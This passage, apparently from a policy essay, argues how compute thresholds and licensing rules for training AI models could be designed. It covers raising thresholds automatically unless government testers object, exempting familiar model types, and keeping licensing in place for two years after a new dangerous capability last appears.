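But better algorithms would also have made each operation more productive. Even at the lowest rate Epoch AI cites, 1.8-fold a year, matching a training run just below the new threshold with the old methods would take more than 100 times as much compute as the original threshold. An automatic rise is therefore safe only if somebody keeps checking what the exempted models can do. The law could let the threshold rise each year unless the government's testers object and publish their evidence. Officials would then have to justify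 keeping a company under the rules, instead of the company having to argue for an exemption.

Thresholds treat all models of the same size alike, so a regulator could also exempt familiar types of model, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA experiments. It could then focus on new training methods, which are the most likely to end a plateau.

Licensing should also be harder to switch off than to switch on. If it began when one model failed a test and ended when the next one passed, the rules could change every few months. A law might keep licensing in place until two years had passed without a new dangerous capability, measured on tests that officials had updated in that time. Companies could then have to file unnecessary applications for up to two years after the danger had passed, costing the industry up to $2bn at the hypothetical rate of $1bn a year. But licensing would not end just because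 people briefly believed that progress had stopped.
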